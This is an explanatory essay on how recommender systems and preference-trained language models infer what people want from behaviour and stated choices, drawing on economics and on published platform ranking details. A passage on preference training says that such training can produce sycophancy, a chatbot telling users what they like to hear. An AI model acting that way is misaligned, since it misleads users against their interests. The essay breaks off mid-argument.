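# Stated preferences, revealed preferences and human values in recommender systems and preference learning

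## What recommenders and preference-trained models learn from

A recommender system chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user based on predictions about that user. Preference learning means training a system on data about what people choose, rate or say they prefer. AI companies use it to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into a chatbot whose answers people like. Both depend on inferring what people want from what they do or say.

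Suppose a woman opens a video app at nine in the evening to watch a twenty-minute lesson on replacing a bicycle chain. The app first shows her a clip of two strangers arguing in a car park. She watches it to the end, then watches more short clips until half past eleven, liking four of them and writing an angry reply to one. She never watches the lesson. At breakfast she says she wasted the evening and would like fewer clips of that sort.

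A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from what she does. Judging by the app's log, she wanted two and a half hours of clips and no bicycle lesson. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants, in a survey, a rating, a setting or an instruction. The preference she stated at breakfast was different from the one in the log.

The remark is not necessarily a better guide to what she wants than the log, because she is tired, a little ashamed, and possibly saying what sounds respectable. Suppose she thought it over on a quiet afternoon and concluded that forty minutes of clips after a hard day suits her fine, and that the chain can wait until Saturday. That conclusion is her *reflective preference*, what she would want after informed and unhurried thought, and it matches neither the log nor the remark. No company has a record of it, and logs and surveys are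 at best evidence about it.

The evening may also have been a *self-control problem*, in which a person makes a choice that she had wanted to avoid and later regrets. The log would look the same if she had changed her mind at five past nine and enjoyed herself.

Values are something else again. A preference ranks options, while a value is something a person takes to matter, and it supplies reasons for the ranking. Two people may both prefer the lesson to the clips, one out of thrift and the other because she loves machines. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so that a list of preferences leaves out much of what a person cares about. Well-being, finally, is how well her life goes for her: her sleep, her health, her friendships. She could prefer late nights, even on reflection,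 and be worse off for them. (Some philosophers hold that well-being just is getting what one prefers, and on their view this last gap closes by definition.)

### From candidates to a feed

An app cannot score every item each time someone opens it, so ranking starts with a smaller pool of candidates. X, formerly Twitter, publishes a description of its "For You" feed along with code (X, 2026). The feed draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts elsewhere on the platform that a machine-learning model selects as promising for that user.

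A second model then takes each candidate and estimates how likely this user is to perform each of several actions on it, such as liking it, replying to it or sharing it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

The recommender sorts the candidates by score and shows the highest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, call this engagement-based ranking. *Engagement* means measured use, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and session length. They point out that this kind of ranking treats a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it, which is the revealed-preference assumption.

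A model learns the probabilities from records of past behaviour, but the company sets the weights, which can matter as much as anything the model has learned. Suppose three videos compete for the top of the woman's feed and, for simplicity, only likes and replies count. All the numbers here are invented, and a like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Video | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
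|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle lesson | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Friend's holiday video | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Car-park argument | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The lesson ranks first and the argument last when the reply weight is 1, and the order is reversed when it is 5. The argument overtakes the friend's video at a weight of about 1.4 and the lesson at about 1.7. Nothing about the woman changes between the last two columns, and the model's predictions about her are equally accurate in both.

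Companies choose the weights largely by experiment. In an *A/B test*, the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product, say one with a reply weight of 1 and one with a reply weight of 5, and compares the two groups after some days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. The company then releases the version that does better on its chosen measure. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms use these tests to find the ranking that best retains users. They also cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

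Platforms therefore use behaviour twice. The ranking model predicts small acts on each post, and the A/B test then measures whether people stay and come back under the whole recipe. If angry replies bring people back, a recipe that produces angry replies passes the test. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) stress in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this does not require a cynical company. A platform that cared only about its users' happiness, and took longer sessions as the sign of it, would run the same tests and ship the same versions.

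An outsider cannot predict a post's reach from the weights alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* gives the example of paying subscribers, whose posts had their scores multiplied by two to four in Twitter's formula. Their reach could have risen by more or less than that, because a higher score changes what users see, which changes what they do, which changes later scores. Only an A/B test would measure the actual effect, and the company keeps its test results private.

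### The signals that platforms document

X has published more about its ranking system than any other platform. Its first release of ranking code, in 2023, was partial, and according to Social Media Today, the company did not keep it up to date. X published far more in August 2026, and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that this release includes the weights. Slashdot commenters objected, fairly, that nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the published code. The same objection applies to every figure below.

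The most detailed account of the release is an unsigned article, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with the help of an AI system. According to the article, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. These include likes, replies, reposts, quotes, private shares, copied links, profile visits, follows and seconds of viewing. They also include negative reactions such as pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, and Social Media Today gives matching figures from a Business Insider reporter's separate reading. Each second of viewing adds 0.004.

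The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and does not count what other people have already done. The weight on a report is negative and 468 times the size of the weight on a like, which led some users to conclude wrongly that one report cancels 468 likes. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like raises it. Reports are rare, so the weight has to be large to have any effect.

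The summed score is then adjusted. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. Another step demotes posts that closely resemble others in the set. These adjustments reflect choices about variety and do not come from predictions of engagement.

X provides a close real counterpart to the invented example. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduces an August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of what had angered them. X responded by changing one weight for one class of posts. Bier called the change a 15x boost for friends' posts, but *A Like Is Worth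 0.5* reports that the code adds 15 to the base reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other, which makes it four times the usual weight. If X's usual weights are applied to the table above, the car-park argument ranks first with 0.525 and the friend's video scores 0.225. The boost raises the friend's video to 0.675, which puts it first. The bicycle lesson stays last with 0.15. Bier says the change cut ragebait sharply and Engadget's writer saw no such reduction in their own feed, but neither remark is a measurement.

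TikTok publishes no comparable weights, but it describes a similar method. It estimates how likely a person is to interact with each video from signals such as the videos they have viewed, liked or shared, and serves the videos that score highest. In an earlier post, TikTok (2023) described recommendation systems as working from "user preferences as expressed through interactions with the app", which is a plain statement of the revealed-preference assumption. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that new users of older networks began by choosing whom to follow, whereas TikTok begins by drawing inferences from signals such as how long someone watches, which leaves users less explicit control.

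The line between revealed and stated preferences is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Pressing a "not interested" button states a preference, but X's system handles it like a click. The model predicts the chance that someone will press the button, and the formula gives that chance a negative weight.

### Training a language model on comparisons

Developers train chatbots on a different kind of evidence. They have the model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count such direct comparisons as stated preferences, since the person gives a judgement on request, though often a quick one.

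Comparisons are too slow and costly to collect for every answer a model might ever write, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for the people. This *reward model* reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Its training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers, a and b, to the chance that a person prefers a:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

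If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. As a's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the choices people made in the recorded comparisons.

Suppose 60 per cent of choices favour a over b. Setting the formula equal to 0.6 gives exp(−(r(a) − r(b))) = 0.4/0.6, so the gap r(a) − r(b) is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. A 90/10 split gives a gap of about 2.2. The choices determine only the gap between the scores, because adding the same constant to both changes no prediction.

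The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of a more general model of choice, *Boltzmann rationality*, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify as the most common such model in the field. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility to the chooser and β is how reliably the chooser picks what is better for them. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows without limit the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. With two options, the general model reduces to Bradley-Terry, and the score gap equals β times the difference in utility. A gap of 0.41 could therefore come from careful raters who see a small difference, careless raters who face a large one, or a crowd in which six people in ten firmly prefer a and four just as firmly prefer b. All three cases would produce the same data and the same scores.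 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the last case in particular, because the usual methods pool many people's choices and so hide the disagreements among them.

In the final stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the chatbot from moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Optimisation exaggerates the preferences reflected in the scores. If six in ten raters preferred answer *a*, a chatbot that only maximised its score would give that answer every time. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

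### What one feed does to many people

A recommender system also affects the people it learns from. The clips the app shows the woman tonight become part of the record it uses to choose tomorrow's, and they may also change her tastes. A *preference shift* is a change that a system causes in what its user wants.

The same loop raises a worry about whole societies, and people often confuse four terms for it. An *information cocoon* is the state of a person whose information has narrowed to what already suits them. A *filter bubble* is an information cocoon created by personalisation software, often without the person's knowledge. An *echo chamber* is a group whose members mostly hear one another repeat opinions they already share, with or without an algorithm. *Fragmentation* is a state of society in which people see such different information that they have fewer topics and facts in common.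 A separate term, *affective polarisation*, means dislike and distrust of people who support the opposing political side, and it can grow even among people who all read the same news.

Ranking feeds by users' stated values might help individual users but make the social effects of recommenders worse. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by the values that person professes. Ziv Epstein, one of its makers, concedes that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

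This raises two questions. Do the signals that recommenders and preference-trained models learn from misrepresent what people value, especially when self-control fails? Does personalised recommendation enclose people in information cocoons and fragment their societies?

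## The view that behaviour is the best evidence of what people want

Economists inferred what people want from their purchases long before apps recorded clicks. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what shoppers buy at given prices and incomes, rather than on pleasure or other inner quantities that nobody could measure. The approach became known as *revealed preference*, and platforms that rank by engagement rely on a loose version of it.

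### What consistent choices reveal

Samuelson's theory requires choices to be consistent. Its basic condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available.

Suppose an app offers the bicycle lesson, the friend's holiday video and the car-park argument in different combinations, and two people each pick one video every time.

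| On offer | Consistent chooser picks | Inconsistent chooser picks |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson, friend's video | Lesson | Lesson |
| Friend's video, argument | Friend's video | Friend's video |
| Lesson, argument | Lesson | Argument |
| All three | Lesson | Argument |

A single ranking, with the lesson first and the argument last, matches every choice the consistent chooser made. The inconsistent chooser picks the lesson over the friend's video, the friend's video over the argument, and the argument over the lesson, so no ranking fits his choices. If he were offered all three at once, any choice would contradict one he made between two of them.

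A consistent record lets an observer predict what the person will pick from the same options. It doesn't show how much she prefers the lesson, why she prefers it, or whether she was glad afterwards. Someone who picked the argument every time would be just as consistent. Inconsistency is also hard to interpret, because the second chooser may have been tired on the day he picked the argument. An economist can allow for this by treating "the lesson when tired" and "the lesson when fresh" as different options, but with enough such distinctions almost any record is consistent.

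The economist Douglas Bernheim notes that, when the axiom holds, "x is revealed preferred to y" means only that the person chooses x and not y from the pair. He and Antonio Rangel proposed a framework that defines welfare directly in terms of choice. Under this definition, the woman's choices determine what is good for her. Platforms need only the weaker claim that her choices are good evidence of what is good for her.

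### Why trust what people do

One argument for that weaker claim is that people have to give something up when they act on a choice. Watching a lesson on bicycle chains takes twenty minutes, while saying that one would watch it takes almost no effort, and people shade such answers towards what sounds respectable. The more people have to give up, the more reason they have to decide carefully. Someone buying a sofa spends several hundred dollars and probably compares a few first. Someone watching the next clip gives up only thirty seconds, and the clip may start by itself, so they have less reason to choose carefully.

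Behaviour also provides data on far more items than questions can. A user who rated ten posts a day would rate 3,650 in a year, on a platform that carries millions. Every swipe adds to the log with no extra effort from her. Developers can train a model on a small set of ratings to predict the rest, as they do with reward models, but more examples from the same person usually improve predictions about her.

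If a platform's staff override a user's picks because they think a documentary would do her more good, they substitute their judgement for hers. Thoma (2020) describes an "anti-paternalist" ideal in economics, under which economists override a person's own views about what she wants only for the sake of other people. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends a milder working presumption in favour of choices that mainly concern the chooser, which is strongest when she is well informed and free of bias. Neither principle is a reason to favour her viewing log over what she said she wanted, however, since both came from her.

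Bernheim gives a reason to prefer choices to self-reports. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, he suggests that people probably don't keep a running total of their well-being, and that they combine the many aspects of an experience only when something requires it, such as a decision or a survey question. If he is right, a survey prompts people to form an overall judgement rather than report one they already had. He still finds self-reports useful as evidence of what people would choose in settings where nobody can observe them making well-informed choices.

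### People who come back

Defenders of engagement-based ranking can also point to retention. Someone may watch one bad clip by accident, but a person who opens an app month after month has had many chances to leave, so the app presumably gives her something she wants.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows when this inference is sound. In its simplest case, nobody watches on impulse. Each item gives the user an average value v and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere, so she opens the app only if v is at least W. After each item, she wants another with probability q. A session then lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) to her. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the average session grows from ten items to twenty and its worth doubles, so under these assumptions longer sessions mean happier users.

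Once the model includes impulse, a viewer may keep watching when she would rather stop, so a long session may no longer be a good sign. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the decision to open the app to the person's forward-looking side, which weighs the whole visit in advance, including the part she expects to regret. In their model, retention is therefore better evidence than watch time, but it is still coarse. A woman will return to a feed that is worth 2 to her each evening and also to one that is worth 10, so the company cannot tell from her return which one it has built. She may also come back because her friends are there and nowhere else.

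### Evidence from online shops

Shops offer a firmer test of this view than feeds do, because shoppers pay for what they choose. Economists measure a buyer's gain as *consumer surplus*, the most she would have paid minus what she did pay. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) used data from a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Some shoppers saw products ranked using predictions about each shopper, while others all saw the same ranking of bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more.

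Shoppers could have bought more only because the retailer had become better at pushing profitable goods. Donnelly and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how people search and inferred the retailer's aims from its rankings. They found that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that consumer surplus still rose substantially. They suggest that retailers may have an incentive to serve shoppers well in order to keep them, which is the retention argument from the company's side. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe these gains as unevenly distributed.

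*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment on nine million shoppers at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer where Zuber works, from January 2020 to December 2021. The comparison group again saw a bestseller ranking. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings were 10 per cent less likely to return a product and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. The fall in returns is especially useful evidence because shoppers decide whether to return a product after seeing it at home, which provides a check on their decision to buy it.

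Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated limiting the algorithm to the last seven days of each shopper's browsing, as under a Safari browser privacy policy. Its predictions became nearly 50 per cent less accurate, and estimated consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18.

Retailers can gain more from recommendations than shoppers do. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) estimated from a field experiment that recommendations created a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8 per cent of total sales. The retailer received two-thirds of it as extra revenue, and shoppers received the remaining third as savings on price, equal to about 1.3 per cent of sales. Shoppers also searched less, with each recommended page replacing 0.63 of a category page and 0.14 of a keyword search page.

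All surplus estimates of this kind are circular, because the economist infers what a product is worth to a shopper from what she clicks and buys. A purchase she could not resist therefore counts as a gain like any other. The bestseller list is also a weak baseline. Beating it shows that a person's own behaviour is a better guide to her tastes than the crowd's, but does not show whether her stated wishes would be a better guide still. It is also uncertain how far results from people choosing furniture apply to people swiping through free clips.

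### Heavy use as a rational plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even addiction, which looks like the clearest case of behaviour misleading us about what people want, can be part of a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. In their theory, past use of a good builds up a stock. A larger stock makes using the good today more valuable, which is why a smoker wants the next cigarette more than a non-smoker wants a first one. The stock can also do harm, for instance to health. The person foresees both effects and takes up the habit only if its benefits outweigh the money spent and the future harm.

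Grossman, Chaloupka and Anderson (1998) call such consumers rational or farsighted. Myopic consumers ignore how today's use will affect their later utility. An invented example shows how the two differ. Smoking gives 5 units of utility to someone who did not smoke the day before and 8 to someone who did. Smoking on day one also harms health, which lowers utility on day two by 6, and nothing after day two counts.

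| Plan | Total if cigarettes are free | Total if they cost 9 on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoke | 0 | 0 |
| Smoke on day one only | −1 | −1 |
| Smoke on day two only | 5 | −4 |
| Smoke on both days | 7 | −2 |

If cigarettes are free, the best plan is to smoke on both days, even counting the harm. If the government announces on day one that cigarettes will cost 9 on day two, the best plan is never to start, even though a cigarette on day one is still free and just as pleasant. A myopic person smokes on day one in either case, because he compares only that day's payoff of 5 with nothing. The theory therefore makes the testable prediction that people who expect a price rise will cut down before it arrives.

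In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed that earlier results supporting this prediction were very fragile. They ran their own test using cigarette tax rises that American states had enacted but not yet brought into force. Monthly consumption fell after the announcements, so smokers do look ahead to some degree. This doesn't show that they are following a plan they approve of, because a smoker who expects to give in tomorrow, and wishes he would not, also has a reason to cut down before the price goes up.

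Becker and Murphy's theory also implies that people end strong addictions by stopping all at once, or going "cold turkey". When past use strongly affects present use, some levels of consumption are unstable, so a small increase from such a level can grow into heavy use and a small decrease can end in abstention. A person who deletes an app after years of long evenings on it would fit this pattern.

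If the theory is right that addicts are carrying out their own best plans, governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm that users do to others. By the same reasoning, a woman who watches clips for three hours a night, knowing that tonight's clips will make tomorrow's harder to resist, may be getting what she wants.

### Choice as the only data

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argued that economics should test its theories on choices alone. In their view, a theory of why people watch clips that was developed from brain scans would add to economics only if it predicted a new pattern of choices, and economists could then test it on choices, without the scans. They also defined welfare as "synonymous with choice behavior" (quoted in Schipper, 2009, *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*). They considered judging welfare by neurological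 or psychological measures a form of social activism, since it leads to advising people to change their preferences or having someone in authority intervene.

People's choices can show that they expect to be tempted, which is probably the best answer to the objection that behaviour cannot reveal temptation. Schipper quotes an example from Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier work. In the morning, a person wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger by noon, so she picks a vegetarian restaurant, where hamburgers will not be on the menu. Her choice of restaurant reveals the conflict without anyone asking her about it. Deleting an app or setting a time limit is the same kind of evidence, and a platform that studied such choices alongside clicks could learn something about self-control from behaviour alone.

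Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), an economics blog post, objects that choices are often not enough to separate what people want from what they believe. Share prices, for example, depend on both investors' preferences and their expectations, so price data alone cannot show which has changed, though a survey of investors' expectations might. Watch logs have the same limitation, since a person may keep swiping because she enjoys the clips or because she wrongly expects the next one to be better. The post adds that choosing any measure of welfare, including one based on people's choices, is a moral decision.

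Schipper's own objection is that choices alone cannot show whose welfare counts. If an economist knows only that something in a closed box picked x over y, Gul and Pesendorfer's definition implies that x was better for it, even if the box contains a machine. Observing more choices would not reveal whether the box holds a person or a machine, because one can build a machine to match any person's picks from a finite set of options. Most economists would not grant the machine any welfare, so they must be relying on knowledge that did not come from choices.

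### Sen's objection

An objection from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen applies more directly to recommenders. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that economists used the single idea of preference to cover too many different things. Suppose the woman watches her friend's holiday video to the end. The log entry is the same whether she enjoyed the video, watches everything that friend posts out of habit, found it dull but felt that a good friend ought to watch, or cares nothing for beaches but is happy that her friend is happy.

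Sen called the last motive *sympathy*. Acting on it serves the woman's own welfare too, because her friend's happiness adds to hers. He used *commitment* for choices in which a person knowingly accepts something worse for herself, for example out of duty. If "preferred" is defined as "chosen" but also taken to mean "better for her", then a person who makes a sacrifice on principle has by definition sacrificed nothing. The motive also affects what an app should show the woman next. Enjoyment is a reason to show her more beaches, and sympathy is a reason to show her more of her friend, but duty may be a reason to show her less of both.

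Defenders of this view reply that further choices can separate motives that a single choice cannot. If a user who watches her friend's beach videos skips strangers' beach videos, she was not watching for the beaches. If she stops watching her friend's videos once the app no longer shows who has viewed them, she was probably watching partly out of duty or for appearances. Gul and Pesendorfer could give a more austere answer, that "utility maximisation" in economics is only another name for choice and so never implied anything about motives.

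That answer is adequate for predicting what she will watch, but it doesn't help a company that claims its feed is good for people. If welfare is defined as choice, whatever she picks is the best for her of what the feed offered, so the claim cannot be false. To test it, the company needs evidence other than the choice itself. A later choice may provide that evidence, as when a shopper returns a wardrobe. But if she watches a dull video out of duty, she has nothing to return, and the simplest way to find out whether it was good for her may be to ask.

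## The view that behaviour misleads when self-control fails

People often give today more weight than any later day, a tendency that economists call *present bias*. Suppose a late evening of clips gives the woman with the video app 5 units of pleasure tonight and 7 units of discomfort tomorrow, when she is tired at work. She gives today a weight of 1 and every future day a weight of 0.6. Tonight the evening is worth 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8 to her, so she watches. The day before, both the pleasure and the discomfort lay in the future, so the same evening was worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2, and she planned an early night. The app's log contains the clips she watched but not her plan.

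Impatience alone doesn't cause this reversal. If each day counted for 0.6 of the day before it, the evening would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.36 × 7 = 0.48 a day ahead and 0.8 on the night, so she would plan to watch and then do it. Under this steady discounting, called *exponential*, delay shrinks the value of an evening but never changes its sign. Becker and Murphy's rational addicts are consistent in the same way. The present-biased woman changes her mind because the weight she gives each day drops sharply between today and tomorrow and then stays level.

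Another common model, *hyperbolic discounting*, uses a smoother curve, for instance multiplying the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. If the $100 is available now, it counts as 100 and the $110 counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If the two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as 3.23 and 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, the $100 is available immediately, and she takes it.

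How behaviour misleads depends on whether people foresee their lapses of self-control. A *naive* person expects to keep to her plan and is surprised each time she doesn't. A *sophisticated* person knows that she will give in, so she may leave her phone in the kitchen. The naive person's log might then show two and a half hours of clips, and the sophisticated person's none. If both would have liked twenty minutes, a company that infers what they want from their logs will be wrong about both.

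### Longer sessions from a worse feed

A host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps may refill it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this example to introduce the full version of their model, in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. This version keeps the item value v, the outside value W and the probability q that the user wants another item, which they call the *span* of her interest, from the simple version. It adds p, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which they call the *moreishness* of the content. When an item does appeal to her impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

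A session then has two parts. While the reflective self still wants more, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she leaves as soon as an item fails to hold her on impulse. The chance that she watches at least one unwanted item is p, the chance that she watches at least two is p², and so on, and these chances add up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. She gains nothing from them and loses W on each. Over the whole session:

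expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows four feeds with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Better content | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Most moreish she will accept | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

If the company tests the more moreish feed and the better feed against the original, it will find that both lengthen sessions from five items to nine. The more moreish feed makes the user worse off by 4 and the better feed makes her better off by 8, but the company cannot distinguish them by session length.

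As the company raises p, sessions get longer until p reaches 10/11. Beyond that point a visit would leave the user worse off, so her reflective self, who decides whether to open the app, stays away, and her sessions drop from fifteen items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. The company would see her use rise steadily until she deleted her account. Becker and Murphy explained such sudden endings without any failure of self-control, so the pattern alone doesn't favour either theory.

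The user quits at that point only because Kleinberg and colleagues assume she is sophisticated, meaning that she can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth. A naive user, who believes she will stop when she has had enough, expects to gain 10 units from every visit however moreish the feed is. At p = 0.95 she watches 19 unwanted items per session and ends up 9 units worse off, but she returns the next evening unless she has learned from experience. This weakens the argument that people who keep coming back must be getting something they want.

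Some moreishness can benefit the user, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. The user's utility then peaks at about 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and a session lasts about six items, compared with 10 for a feed with nothing moreish in it. Session length keeps rising beyond this peak to nearly twenty items, at which point her utility is again zero.

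Session length can also be misleading when the user doesn't act on impulse. If someone spreads the bicycle lesson over many short videos, each might be worth only 1.5 but leave the user wanting the next with probability 0.9. She would watch ten items on average instead of five, and gain 5 instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions differs from the one that is best for the user, its content is more moreish, or it has a longer span and less value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement serves users almost as well as possible.

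Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out which kind of content it has. It could count users as well as minutes. With the numbers above, people open the original feed if their time is worth less than 3 per item elsewhere, but they open the more moreish one only if their time is worth less than about 1.67. If sessions lengthen while people whose time is worth more elsewhere stop coming, the feed has probably become more moreish. The company could also insert breaks, which give the reflective self a chance to leave, and see how many people do. Or it could ask people how long they meant to stay. If they meant to watch five items and watched nine, p/(1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8.

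Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to data from any platform. The model also assumes that a user's tastes don't change with what she watches. Their methods for detecting moreishness depend on further assumptions, for instance that a break lets her reflective self take control and doesn't just annoy her. They acknowledge that a company cannot learn such things from behavioural data alone.

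### When a good recommendation fails

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is about when people stop watching. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask instead what people choose to watch on services such as YouTube and Netflix, where they pick from a menu. Each item has two scores for each user. *Enrichment* is the value she gets from watching it, and *temptation* is its immediate appeal. She picks whatever has the highest choice score:

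choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment at the moment of choosing. Her *outside option* is whatever she would do if she watched nothing on the service. In this invented example, λ is 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Clip | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Good series | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
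| Outside option | 4 | 5 | 4.6 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, she turns it down for the outside option and gets 4. If it recommends only the clip, she watches it and gets 3, which is less than she would get with no recommendation. Recommending only the series is best for her, because it is tempting enough for her to pick and gives her 6. But if the service also shows the clip, she picks the clip and her enrichment falls to 3.

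Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to menus and find that an extra recommendation can harm the user, whereas in standard theory it does no harm because the user can ignore it. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an impulse, a menu of ten has a 65 per cent chance of setting off at least one. But more options also give the reflective self better things to choose from, so the best menu length depends on how strongly the items make the user want more.

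Anwar and colleagues' rule is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user will get if she turns it down. They prove that no other strategy gives users more enrichment over many rounds, provided the company knows all the scores and how often each outside option is available. Under this rule, the right recommendation depends on what else the user could be doing. If her outside option scored below 4.4 on three evenings out of four, she would watch the documentary on those evenings and average 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, which is better than the 6 from the series. One of the three researchers kept a Netflix DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months and returned it unwatched, then finally saw the film on a fifteen-hour flight.

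Sometimes the service should recommend nothing. If the outside option is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is 4.2. Each of the three recommendations would draw the student away from revising and is worth less to her. A company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to follow the rule here.

Nobody can observe enrichment or temptation directly, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them by combining clicks with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, which is plausible because rating usually involves more reflection. The company also needs to know how enriching people's outside options are on average, which it might learn from a short survey.

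Anwar and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 simulated users and 250 invented items, and it gave users more enrichment than each of four alternatives. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the outside options were worse than what the platform offered, because it kept users on the platform. They give the example of cat videos, which may not be enriching but can keep someone away from online gambling.

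Their test on real data used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It does not record which films people saw recommended or passed over, so Anwar and colleagues sampled users and films, ordered each user's viewing by when she rated each film, and generated the recommendations she might have seen. They treated the ratings as pure measures of enrichment and used them to estimate the rest of the model. In fifty rounds of simulated viewing, their rule gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

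This test shows that the method can be applied to a real catalogue, but not that it would make real viewers better off. The simulated viewers chose exactly as the model assumes, and the rule used the model's estimates as if they were correct. Anwar and colleagues had already proved the rule optimal under those conditions, so it was almost certain to do best.

### Why more data does not settle it

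Suppose the woman had set a bedtime reminder, so the company could also see her plan, and then watched clips until half past eleven. Present bias explains this if the clips gave her a pleasure of 5 and she gave the later harm of 7 a weight of only 0.6 while watching. But she may instead weigh all days equally. She may have planned to stop because she expected a pleasure of 5, which was not worth a harm of 7, and then kept watching because the clips were unusually good and gave her 8. Both explanations fit everything she did, but the app harmed her if the first is right and benefited her if the second is.

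Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They treat behaviour as the result of a hidden *reward function*, which describes what the person values, and a hidden *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the actions has to infer both.

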